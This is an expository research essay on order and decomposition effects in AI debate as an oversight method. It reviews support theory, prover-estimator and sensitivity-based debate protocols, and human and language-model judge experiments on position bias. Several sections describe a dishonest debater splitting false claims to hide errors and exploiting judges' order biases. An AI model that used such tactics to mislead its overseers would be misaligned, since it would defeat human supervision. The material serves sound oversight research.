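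Path dependence can matter even when the questions have no explicit order. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses the model to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same problem is presented differently. On their account, the presentation can determine which background propositions a person considers before deciding, and in what order. If the person's leanings conflict, that order can change the decision. A subquestion's wording could therefore affect the answer even when the list of subquestions stays the same.

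### Parts that add up to more than the whole

People's probability judgments also change when someone splits an event into parts. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. They call listing the possibilities a description covers "unpacking", and it generally raises the description's judged probability.

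In the theory, each description has a degree of support, s, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "death from natural causes" has a support of 3 and "death from unnatural causes" has a support of 1. The judged probabilities are 75% and 25%, which add up to 100%. If someone replaces "natural causes" with "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause", and each has a support of 2, their total support is 6 and the judged probability of a natural death rises to 86%.

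Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this with doctors and medical students. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given a longer list that separated three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, from "none of the above". Everyone knew that the probabilities had to add up to 100%. Doctors with the short list gave an average of 50% to everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, while those with the long list gave 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

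In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv considered a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack. Each judged only one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives the admission but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

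The judged probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they exceeded it when there were more than two possibilities, as support theory predicts. People weren't simply exaggerating whatever they were asked about. When 149 medical students in Toronto judged the same patient, half put his chance of surviving the admission at 78% and the other half put his chance of dying at 21%, for a total of 99%.

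Rescaling the four figures to add up to 100% doesn't restore agreement. It lowers the patient's estimated chance of dying during the admission from 14% to about 9%, purely because survival was divided into three parts. Someone who wanted a lower figure could get one by dividing survival into more parts.

Redelmeier and colleagues also found an effect on a treatment decision. They described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and told all of them that many diagnoses were possible. 20% recommended a brain scan when the description named only sinusitis as an example, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious possibilities.

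The direct answer is not necessarily the right one. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that a longer list reminds doctors of diagnoses they had overlooked, a benefit amplification is supposed to provide. They advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. But they compare the effect to a coastline, whose measured length grows as the map becomes more detailed. This raises the question of when to stop in HCH, where the human can always ask for more detail.

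### A false claim nobody can find

Debaters choose how to split a claim in order to win, and a dishonest one can choose a split that hides the error. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x itself is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. Bob can run a fast test which shows that x is not prime, so he knows at least one of Alice's claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one, so Bob has to guess which range to pick. Alice then divides that range again, and the debate will probably end at a small range that contains no factor.

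Researchers call this severe form of dependence on the decomposition the obfuscated arguments problem. The debaters could settle the question quickly, in Bob's favor, by going through the steps of the fast test, but Alice's search for factors gives her a good chance of winning with a false answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that the problem also arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

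Their solution, first published in 2025, gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits the claim. Bob, the estimator, only has to give probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random draw made with Bob's probability.
2. Alice declares that Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
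3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she declared, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue. Bob's probability for it becomes the number in dispute, and the debate returns to step 2.
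6. When no further split is left, a human judges the last claim, and that judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose a claim is true but Bob gives it only 20%, and Alice declares this too low. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%, he has contradicted himself, and Alice gains on average 0.7 times the stakes for that round. Bob can avoid the contradiction by understating the subclaims too. Alice then pursues the one he understated most, and he faces the same choice. The stakes rise each round, so if he keeps understating until the human judgment, he loses more than he has gained.

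Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives a 10% chance to each of the ten possibilities in which exactly one subclaim is false. These probabilities imply that the main claim is false, as he said at the start, so Alice gains nothing there. They also give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and declares 90% too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Bob therefore no longer has to find the error, as long as he is suitably uncertain about where it is.

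Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with moderately more computing power who can prevent her from gaining, on average, from false answers. How much more he needs depends on the number of subclaims. With eleven subclaims, Bob has to consider 2,048 combinations, and the computation required in the proof grows even faster than the number of combinations, so the theory is restricted to a small number of subclaims.

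### Stable decompositions

Bob's new role also lets him cast doubt on an honest Alice's correct argument by giving each part a probability that is slightly too low. If the argument is sensitive to small changes in these probabilities, the understatements add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that honesty wins therefore requires that Alice can answer all the subclaims and that her decomposition is stable.

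The definition considers the correct answers to the subclaims and supposes that each one gets replaced by a wrong answer with a probability of at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

the probability that the combined answer changes ≤ ρ × ε.

This has to hold however the errors are related to each other. An earlier version of the paper used a definition based on conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version limits the overall chance of error in each subanswer.

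In their example, the question is whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, one sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, would have to turn out to be flawed. If each supportive study has a 25% chance of being flawed, and exactly a quarter of them are flawed in every case, the majority reverses every time. The decomposition is therefore ρ-stable with ρ = 4.

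A decomposition with eleven subclaims shows how much the combining rule matters. Suppose each subanswer is wrong 5% of the time. The table shows how often the combined answer is right if the errors are independent, and how often it is right if they fall in the most damaging pattern:

| Combining rule and correct subanswers | Independent errors | Worst pattern | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and all eleven are | 57% | 45% | 11 |
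| A majority must be true, and all eleven are | Over 99.99% | 91% | About 1.8 |
| A majority must be true, and six of eleven are | 79% | 70% | 6 |

A conjunction fails if any one subanswer is wrong, so it does worst when no two errors occur together. A majority of eleven fails only if at least six are wrong. But majority voting isn't inherently stable, because when the correct result is six to five, an error in any one of the six can reverse it.

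The protocol's guarantee for honest provers requires stability, but its guarantee against dishonest ones does not. If every split that Alice can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true and both debaters know it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish a true argument of that kind from a false one. This is an obvious problem for mathematical proofs, since every step has to be right. The researchers suggest that debaters could instead submit the mathematical parts of an argument in a form that a computer can check.

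### Paying for sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each, and her answers have to imply the claim under a combining rule that everyone accepted at the start. Bob checks how sensitive the result is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the combining rule, and Alice splits that one. A human judges the claim at the end of the chain.

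Fractional block sensitivity comes from the study of how many inputs an algorithm has to read. A block is a set of subanswers that would reverse the combined answer if they all changed together. The sensitivity is the largest number of blocks, counting fractions, that can fit into the decomposition without using any subanswer more than once in total. When all eleven subclaims of a conjunction are true, each one is a block, so the sensitivity is 11. In a unanimous majority vote among eleven subanswers, the smallest blocks have six members, so the sensitivity is 11/6, or about 1.8. These values match ρ in the table above, and the two measures are always equal because the most damaging pattern of errors spreads them over the blocks in this way.

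Bob can use the same calculation to decide where to look. Suppose Alice wants to show that most of the papers in a field support an assumption, and she claims that two thirds do. If most don't, she is wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. If she claims 50 out of 99, a single error could be enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol doesn't allow her to rely on such a narrow margin, even if her count is correct.

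If a debate has d levels and the sensitivity is at most ρ at every level, a false main claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 147 times would catch a false claim at least 90% of the time and require 147 human judgments. With 99 subclaims per split, checking the entire tree would require 970,299 judgments.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. On every question, each debater does best by following the honest strategy, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the strategy that protects Bob depends on how Alice cheats, and the guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions.

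*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the human questions and read the answers. For a tree in which the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level and all the final questions are different, being right 90% of the time takes at least 0.8 × ρᵈ human judgments, or 52 in the example with three levels. The result is called instance optimality because it applies to each particular tree, not only to the hardest ones. However, the proof keeps the tree fixed, so it shows how many judgments are needed to check one decomposition and doesn't compare the answers from two.

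### Stable splits can still disagree

Two decompositions can both be stable and still give different answers, as the physicians' judgments of the heart patient show. Suppose a human judge answers yes to any question to which the physicians gave an average probability above 50%. The judge will say yes when asked whether the patient will live more than ten years, because the average was 69%.

Alice could instead split the question into three: whether he will die during this admission, later within the year, or between one and ten years from now. A yes to any of these means he won't live more than ten years. The averages were 14%, 26% and 55%, so the judge answers no, no and yes. These answers imply that he won't live more than ten years, the opposite of the direct answer.

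The split is logically sound and as stable as possible. Only a change in the third answer can reverse the result, so ρ = 1, and small random errors in the answers would rarely change the result. The two paths disagree because the judge's settled opinions contradict each other, and a stable split doesn't remove that contradiction.

The theorems' assumptions exclude this case. They assume a human judgment oracle that gives a single fixed answer to every basic question. The imagined judge meets this assumption, as does the majority of the three answerers in the passport example. The theorems also assume that every question has a correct answer, and that an acceptable combining rule always produces it from correct subanswers. Two acceptable splits must therefore agree by definition, since both lead to the correct answer to the main question. The judge's four replies about the heart patient cannot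 all be correct.

The second assumption matters more for questions about values. Suppose the vacationer asks nine questions about the stay and decides by majority, and Bali wins all nine. If they asked nine questions about the journey instead, Alaska would win all nine. If each subanswer had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, each majority would be wrong only about three times in 100,000, yet the two splits give different answers. At most one of them can be acceptable in the theory's sense. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires that human judgment can easily verify that a combining rule is correct. To do that here, the vacationer would have to know how much the stay matters compared with the journey, which is much of what they wanted help deciding.

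Neither protocol tests whether different decompositions give different answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require only that Alice can find one stable decomposition, and they expect her to learn to choose it during training because she loses on average with the others. They also name systematic errors in human judgment as a problem for future protocols. In the newer protocol, Bob can object that a decomposition is too sensitive or pursue one of its subclaims, but he cannot propose a different decomposition and show that it leads to the opposite answer.

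## Experiments with human judges

People, unlike the ideal judges in the theory, often reach different verdicts when the same evidence comes in a different order. Whether early or late evidence has more influence depends on the task.

### The belief-adjustment model

The standard psychological account comes from Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*. In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts from a current opinion, the anchor, and moves it a little for each new piece of evidence. Let S be the person's belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and let s be the strength of the new evidence, from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). When people are judging whether a claim is true, the rule is

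new S = S + β(1 − S)s, if the evidence supports the claim;

new S = S + αSs, if the evidence counts against it.

The constants α and β, also between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence. Support raises a belief by a fraction of its distance from certainty, while an objection lowers it by a fraction of its current strength. The same objection therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues tested this prediction on experts in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

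Suppose the vacationer is undecided about Alaska, and α and β are both 1. There is one argument for Alaska and one against it, each with strength 0.5.

| | Start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable argument first | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Unfavorable argument first | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |

The argument that comes last has more influence. The two orders end 25 points apart, which is the product of the two strengths (0.5 × 0.5), and the gap would be the same wherever the vacationer had started. Order should therefore matter most when strong arguments conflict. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that support this prediction. Late evidence weighed more when the evidence conflicted, and the effect grew as the pieces differed more in perceived value. Training the participants did not remove the effect.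 The model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains in applying the model to auditors.

In a six-turn debate where every turn has strength 0.5 and Alice speaks first, the judge's belief in her answer goes to 75%, 38%, 69%, 34%, 67% and finally 34%, so Bob wins because he spoke last.

This calculation assumes that the judge updates after every turn. Someone who waits until the end may instead take the first argument as the anchor and adjust once for a general impression of everything after it, usually by too little. Early evidence then weighs more. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to do this only with simple material, since complex material forces them to digest each piece as it arrives. They also expected attention to flag over a long series, which shifts weight back to the beginning.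 For conflicting evidence, the predictions are:

| | Judge gives an opinion after each item | Judge gives one opinion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Few items, simple | Late evidence weighs more | Early evidence weighs more |
| Few items, complex | Late evidence weighs more | Late evidence weighs more |
| Many items | Shift towards early evidence | Shift towards early evidence |

Asking people for interim opinions can change their final judgment. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) describes earlier experiments in which later words in a list of personality traits had more influence when people had to give a rating after each word. This complicates the check that Irving and colleagues proposed, because asking for the judge's opinion during a debate could strengthen the last speaker's position.

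### Order in mock trials

Mock-jury experiments come closer to debate, since two sides argue for opposite verdicts. Costabile and Klein (2005), in *Finishing Strong*, found that mock jurors were more likely to convict when the incriminating evidence came late in the trial than when it came early. The model predicts this result for complex material.

Pennington and Hastie (1988) found a larger effect of a different kind in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*. They gave mock jurors the evidence from a murder case and varied only its order within each side's case. The evidence followed either the order of events, so that it read like a story, or the order in which witnesses might testify, which scattered the events. When the prosecution's evidence was in story order and the defense's was in witness order, 78% of jurors voted guilty, compared with 31% when the orders were swapped.

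Pennington and Hastie explained this result by proposing that jurors try to build a story of what happened and then choose the verdict that fits it, which gives an advantage to the side whose story is easier to build. A running score of the evidence doesn't explain the result well. In a debate whose judge knows nothing about the case, the first speaker may supply the story the judge uses.

### Detective stories at Brown University

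Liu and colleagues at Brown University reported a large advantage for the first speaker in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious.

Each debate had six turns. Both sides described the scene, then made their accusations, then gave rebuttals, and the same side went first at every stage. Liu and colleagues planned which facts each turn would use and barred new evidence from the rebuttals. This gave the second speaker less room than usual to exploit what the first had said, so the study comes closer to testing presentation order than speaking order.

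The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. The remaining 369 each judged one debate without seeing the original story. They had to open the turns in order but could look back at earlier ones, and they named the culprit only after the sixth turn. Each participant was paid $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct choice.

There were 68 debates, of which four were plain and 64 had one side's arguments rewritten to exploit a known bias in human judgment. The rewriting was the main subject of the study, and it moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. The differences by order were larger:

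| | True side spoke first | True side spoke second | Gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 369 participants | 63% correct | 41% correct | 21.5 points (11.6 to 31.5) |
| The 72 who judged a plain debate | 75% correct | 32% correct | 42.5 points (21.6 to 63.4) |

The more dramatic result in the second row comes from only four transcripts, one for each story, so a quirk in one of them could have a large influence. Without those participants, the overall figures are 60% and 43% for the 297 people who judged a rewritten debate.

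Across both orders, participants correctly named the culprit 190 times out of 369, barely better than chance. They sided with the first speaker 61% of the time. Judges who had no idea who was guilty but sided with the first speaker at that rate would be right 61% of the time when the truth came first and 39% when it came second. Participants' accuracy was only two percentage points higher in each case.

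The direction is surprising because the theory of debate gives the advantage to whoever speaks last. It's also unclear whether the belief-adjustment model predicts it. Participants gave a single verdict at the end, which in that model favors early evidence if the material is simple, but six speeches full of clues aren't simple. The story the first speaker tells in the opening turn is a plausible explanation, though the experiment didn't test it.

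### Two stories against two others

A simpler possibility is that some of the stories were harder than others. Liu and colleagues fixed the speaking order within each story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in *Our Quarterback Is Missing* and *The Diamond Necklace*, and second in *The Missing Briefcase* and *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy*. Comparing truth-first with truth-second debates therefore also means comparing the first two stories with the other two.

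Suppose that speaking first adds e points to a side's chance of winning and speaking second takes e points away. Let D₁ be the accuracy that people would have on the first two stories if order made no difference, and D₂ the same for the other two. Then

gap = (D₁ + e) − (D₂ − e) = (D₁ − D₂) + 2e.

The figures in the table don't show whether speaking first helped, because the study measured only the 21.5-point gap. If the two pairs of stories were equally hard, speaking first gave an advantage of about 11 points. If the first pair was 21.5 points easier, speaking first had no effect, and if that pair was easier still, speaking first was a disadvantage.

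Liu and colleagues write that position effects "can be estimated without confounding" because they balanced the speaking order. The true side spoke first in half the stories, and the rewritten side spoke first about as often as second. This balance keeps order from biasing their estimate of the rewriting's effect, but it doesn't separate the effect of order from differences between stories. The regression in the appendix on speaking order has only one predictor, whether the focal side spoke first or second. Adding a term for each story wouldn't help, because the story determines the order.

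Other figures in the appendices suggest how hard each story was. The accuracy figures below come from the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analyzed. The website figures give the culprit's share of the guilty votes that readers cast against either the culprit or the rival. The last column shows how many of six language models named the culprit after reading the plain debate.

| Story | True side | Participants' accuracy | Website readers | Language models |
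|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |

The two truth-second stories differ by 22 points despite having the same speaking order, so factors other than order can produce a difference as large as the reported order gap. The reported significance level, p < .001, depends on treating the 369 verdicts as independent evidence about order, but order varied only between four stories. If order had no effect, the two easiest stories would still share a speaking order one time in three.

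The website votes support a real order effect. Readers found the quarterback and leprechaun stories about equally easy, yet participants did 21 points better on the one where the truth came first. For the necklace and briefcase stories, which readers found about equally hard, the difference was 37 points. The truth-first stories weren't easier for the language models either. The models were right in 5 of 12 cases when the truth came first and 8 of 12 when it came second, although a preference for the second speaker could also produce that pattern.

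Neither check is conclusive, because the website's readers had the full stories and the participants had only the debates. A debate can make a hard story easier by pointing to the right clue. In *The Diamond Necklace*, for example, the true side could argue that Fiona Duncan's pointed heels would leave dents in the bedroom carpet. Participants who relied on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. Of the 56 people who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence, 53 had judged one of the two truth-first stories.

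The true side had much less evidence to use in *The Missing Briefcase*, where a famous thief poses as one of four train porters. The official solution clears the innocent rival suspect because he forgot a passenger's name and became flustered, which a master criminal supposedly wouldn't do. One participant complained, "There isn't enough evidence to link either porter to the crime", and guessed wrong. Participants would plausibly have made many errors on this story in either order.

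Speaking first probably did help to some extent, given the website votes, but the study doesn't show how much.

### What a crossed design would need

A crossed design tests every story in both orders. Half of the people assigned to the briefcase story would read a debate in which the true side goes first, and the other half one in which it goes second. The story's difficulty would affect both groups equally, so it would cancel out of the difference between them. Averaging these differences over the stories would give the effect of order.

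Testing both speaking orders would have required more debates and a decision about how to reverse them, but not more participants. With 369 people divided evenly between the orders, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap. Swapping finished speeches within each stage would test presentation order. That works for the descriptions and accusations, but the last rebuttal may answer the one before it, so a judge could read a reply before the speech it answers. Generating new debates with the speakers reversed avoids this problem, but researchers would then need several debates per story in each order so that chance differences in wording average out.

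More stories would also help, because order might matter much more when the evidence is thin, as in the briefcase story, than when one clue is decisive. Four stories are too few to tell, but a few dozen would let researchers estimate how much the effect varies. Carro and colleagues, whose study had 507 participants, came closer to a crossed design by preparing 100 debates in both orders.

Even a crossed design would give only a lower limit on the flip rate, since different people would judge each order. Reporting the gap between orders for each story would at least show whether order pushed verdicts towards the truth in some stories and away from it in others.

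### How earlier studies handled order

Earlier experiments tested whether debate helps people find the right answer, and treated order mainly as something to control for. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read, after hearing from human debaters who had read them. The judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they consulted a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

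Michael and colleagues assigned the answers to the debaters at random, so speaking order was not systematically tied to honesty. After trying out the format, they had both debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, partly to stop the first debater from framing the whole dispute and partly because a dishonest debater who went second could have built a story around the honest debater's opening. They kept the later rounds sequential because a continuous exchange was easier for judges to follow.

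Their main results don't separate debates in which the honest side spoke first in those later rounds from debates in which it spoke second, so an advantage for either position could have averaged out. The belief-adjustment model gives some reason to look for one, since these judges stated their probabilities after every round and debater B always spoke last before they did. The researchers released a dataset of the debates, so someone could still check for a difference. With 154 human debates, however, only a gap of around 17 points or more would be likely to show clearly.

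The judges could also choose when to stop, which creates another kind of path dependence. They reached the wrong verdict in 24 of the debates. In six of those, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater had answered the other. In two, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, so the debater who had lost the judge's support had no chance to reply. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

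*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models instead of humans as debaters, again with questions about stories the judges had not read. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Both debaters wrote each round simultaneously, so the only order that could affect the verdict was the order in which their arguments were presented.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions about COVID-19. The 68 participants, half of them skeptical of the scientific mainstream, judged factual claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Over three rounds, debater A spoke first, then debater B, then the judge, who could question either debater. Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate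 to 70.1% after it.

Debater B spoke last in every round because the sequence was fixed. Rahman and colleagues analyzed the results by the judges' prior beliefs, confidence, experience with language models and location, but their main analysis includes no term for speaking order. The effect of speaking order on accuracy would depend on which debater defended which answer. If debater A always argued that the claim was true, for example, an advantage for the first speaker would raise accuracy on true claims and lower it on false ones, and these changes could largely cancel out in the average. Reading the debate improved accuracy by 6.9 points in this study, so an order effect half the size of the gap in the detective stories would be larger than that improvement.

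## Experiments with language models as judges

A language model can judge the same debate twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, without remembering its first verdict. Researchers can therefore count the questions on which reversing the order changes the verdict, which is hard to do with people. They test the effect of presentation order by swapping finished arguments, and the effect of speaking order by comparing debates in which the debaters take turns with debates in which they speak simultaneously.

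### The same arguments in both orders

In their 2026 study of human and model judges, Carro and colleagues varied only the order of presentation. Their 100 pairs of statements concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Both sides argued simultaneously, so either could be presented first in each round.

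The researchers also gave model judges a background belief in their instructions. For supersonic flight, the correct belief was that such aircraft exist, and the false one was that nobody has built one that works reliably. Each judge chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. Three small open models with correct beliefs did much better when the true side came first:

| Judge | Before the debate | True side first | True side second | Average of both orders | Possible flip rate |
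|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% | 74.1% | 31.0% to 51.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 33.0% to 60.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% | 62.0% | 65.5% to 75.9% |

The last column applies the earlier bounds on the flip rate to the two accuracies. Even at the lowest possible rates, order alone changed almost a third of Qwen's and Llama's verdicts and nearly two thirds of Gemma's. Rerun noise would affect both orders equally, so it can't explain the gaps between them, but it could account for some of the flips above the minimum.

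All three judges improved on their first answers when the true side came first and got much worse when it came second. The losses outweighed the gains, so debate made each judge worse on average. Qwen gained 8 points in the first case and lost 23 in the second, for an average loss of 7.

Qwen and Llama chose whichever argument came first about two thirds of the time, and Gemma did so 83% of the time. Human judges in Liu and colleagues' study, which used detective stories, sided with the first speaker 61% of the time, although the effect of speaking order in that study can't be separated from the difficulty of the stories.

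The assigned beliefs didn't cause the order effect. Without assigned beliefs, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. With false beliefs, all three models were usually wrong, but they still did better when the true side came first. Qwen's accuracy, for example, was 21.9% with the true side first and 5.1% with it second.

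The judge's instructions listed the two claims as Statement 1 and Statement 2 before the debate began. If these labels moved with the arguments, the gap could come from a preference for the claim listed first rather than for the argument read first. Swapping the labels while leaving the debate unchanged would distinguish these two effects, though either one would make the verdict depend on something that should not matter.

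### Steadier verdicts from larger models

Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, showed no significant order effect in the same study. With correct beliefs, it was right 90.9% of the time when the true side came first and 96.0% when that side came second. With false beliefs, the figures were 7.1% and 9.1%. The bounds imply a flip rate of 5% to 13% with correct beliefs and 2% to 16% with false beliefs.

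Carro and colleagues report only averages over the two orders for the GPT and Gemini judges, but the upper bound on the flip rate needs only the average. It is twice the share of right verdicts or twice the share of wrong ones, whichever is smaller. The table gives each judge's accuracy after the debate, with the highest possible flip rate in parentheses:

| Judge | No assigned belief | Correct belief | False belief |
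|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% (42%) | 93% (13%) | 8% (16%) |
| GPT-4o | 85% (30%) | 95% (10%) | 27% (54%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% (19%) | 99% (1%) | 6% (11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% (17%) | 100% (0%) | 20% (40%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% (8%) | 100% (0%) | 8% (15%) |

The low ceilings are only partly reassuring, because these models could mostly answer the questions without the debate. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was right 93% of the time before it read anything. A judge that can already answer correctly can ignore the debate, so its stability here is little evidence that it would be stable on the harder questions debate is meant for.

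A stable judge can also be wrong almost every time. GPT-5.2 with false beliefs gave the wrong answer 94% of the time, though changing the order could have flipped its answer on at most 11% of questions. Reading the debates made it less accurate, since it had been right 17% of the time beforehand. Changing the order shifted Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by at most 5 points, while replacing a correct background belief with a false one shifted it by 85. Part of that gap comes from the instructions, which told the judge to rely only on the assigned belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge. The judge could revise the belief if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, but seldom did.

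### The human judges in the same study

The rise in human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is an average over presentation orders. Of the 92 participants, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one after reading the debate and four switched the other way. Carro and colleagues don't report separate results for those who read the true side first and those who read it second, so the average could hide an order effect like the one in the small models.

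Comparing these two groups would be useful, but 92 people are too few. Split evenly, they would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it were at least about 29 points. Participants in the group discussion experiments also judged a debate alone before talking to anyone, and adding them brings the total to over 300 people, enough to detect a gap of about 16 points. The researchers have published their data, so someone could make this comparison without recruiting anyone.

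### When the second speaker can reply

In 2025, Carro and colleagues compared sequential and simultaneous debate on 145 questions without an agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Four models debated one another in all six possible pairings, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. In the sequential format, each pairing debated every question twice, with each model opening once, which produced 290 verdicts per pairing.

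If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290 debates, and would win 162 or more only about 3% of the time. The study reports that the second speaker won significantly more than half in every pairing except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, according to the description of a chart in the appendix, the second speaker's estimated win rate is above 50% in every pairing, but the margin of error excludes an even split only in "several cases".

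Carro and colleagues attribute the second speaker's advantage to a bias in the judge. Each model opened once per question, so a difference in debating skill can't explain it. But the first speaker also chose which side to defend, leaving the other to the second speaker. The researchers told the debaters that the judge held views opposed to their own, and the models often switched sides to match those views. The real judge had no such views and was instructed to be objective. Models were also more persuasive when they defended what they believed. So the first speaker may often have picked the harder side to defend and left the easier one to the second speaker.

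A modest imbalance of this kind would be enough. On a typical question, the judge chose the same side in about 86% of the sequential debates. Suppose the first speaker took the side the judge tended to prefer in 40% of debates and left it to the second speaker in 60%. Even if order had no effect at all, the second speaker would win

0.6 × 86% + 0.4 × 14% ≈ 57%

of the time, or about 166 debates out of 290. That would count as a significant second-speaker advantage.

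Having each model open once doesn't solve this problem, because if both models choose the same side when they open, that side speaks first in both debates. A clean test would assign the sides, then have each side of each question open once against the same opponent. The theory of debate predicts an advantage for the second speaker, so the effect may well be real, but this experiment doesn't establish how much of it is due to order.

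The format also affected how the debaters ranked. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players:

| Debater | Sequential | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 |
| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 |

GPT-4o came last in sequential debate but clearly beat Gemini in simultaneous debate. Someone using debates to decide which of these two models argues better could get a different answer by changing the format.

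The judge in the 2025 study seemed to prefer the second speaker in sequential debates, while the small judges in the 2026 study preferred the first argument in simultaneous ones. Carro and colleagues conclude in the later study that position bias depends on both the format and the judge. Since the two studies also used different questions and debaters, comparing them can't show which difference explains the judges' opposite preferences.

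Removing the rebuttals would take away much of the second speaker's opportunity to respond, but it may reduce accuracy only slightly. In 2026 tests on logic, mathematics and programming problems, one model proposed a solution and another criticised it before a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Dropping the later rebuttals changed the judges' overall score by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all eight combinations of models and tasks. The averages don't show how many individual verdicts changed. The critic's opening also always came after the proposed solution, so these tests can't rule out an effect of presentation order.

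### The same answer whoever argues

The verdicts in the 2025 study were fairly consistent. For each question, Carro and colleagues calculated how often the judge gave its more common answer. The average was 85.9% across the 12 sequential debates, 84.5% across the 24 verdicts on simultaneous debates, and 77.7% across eight sessions of consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions.

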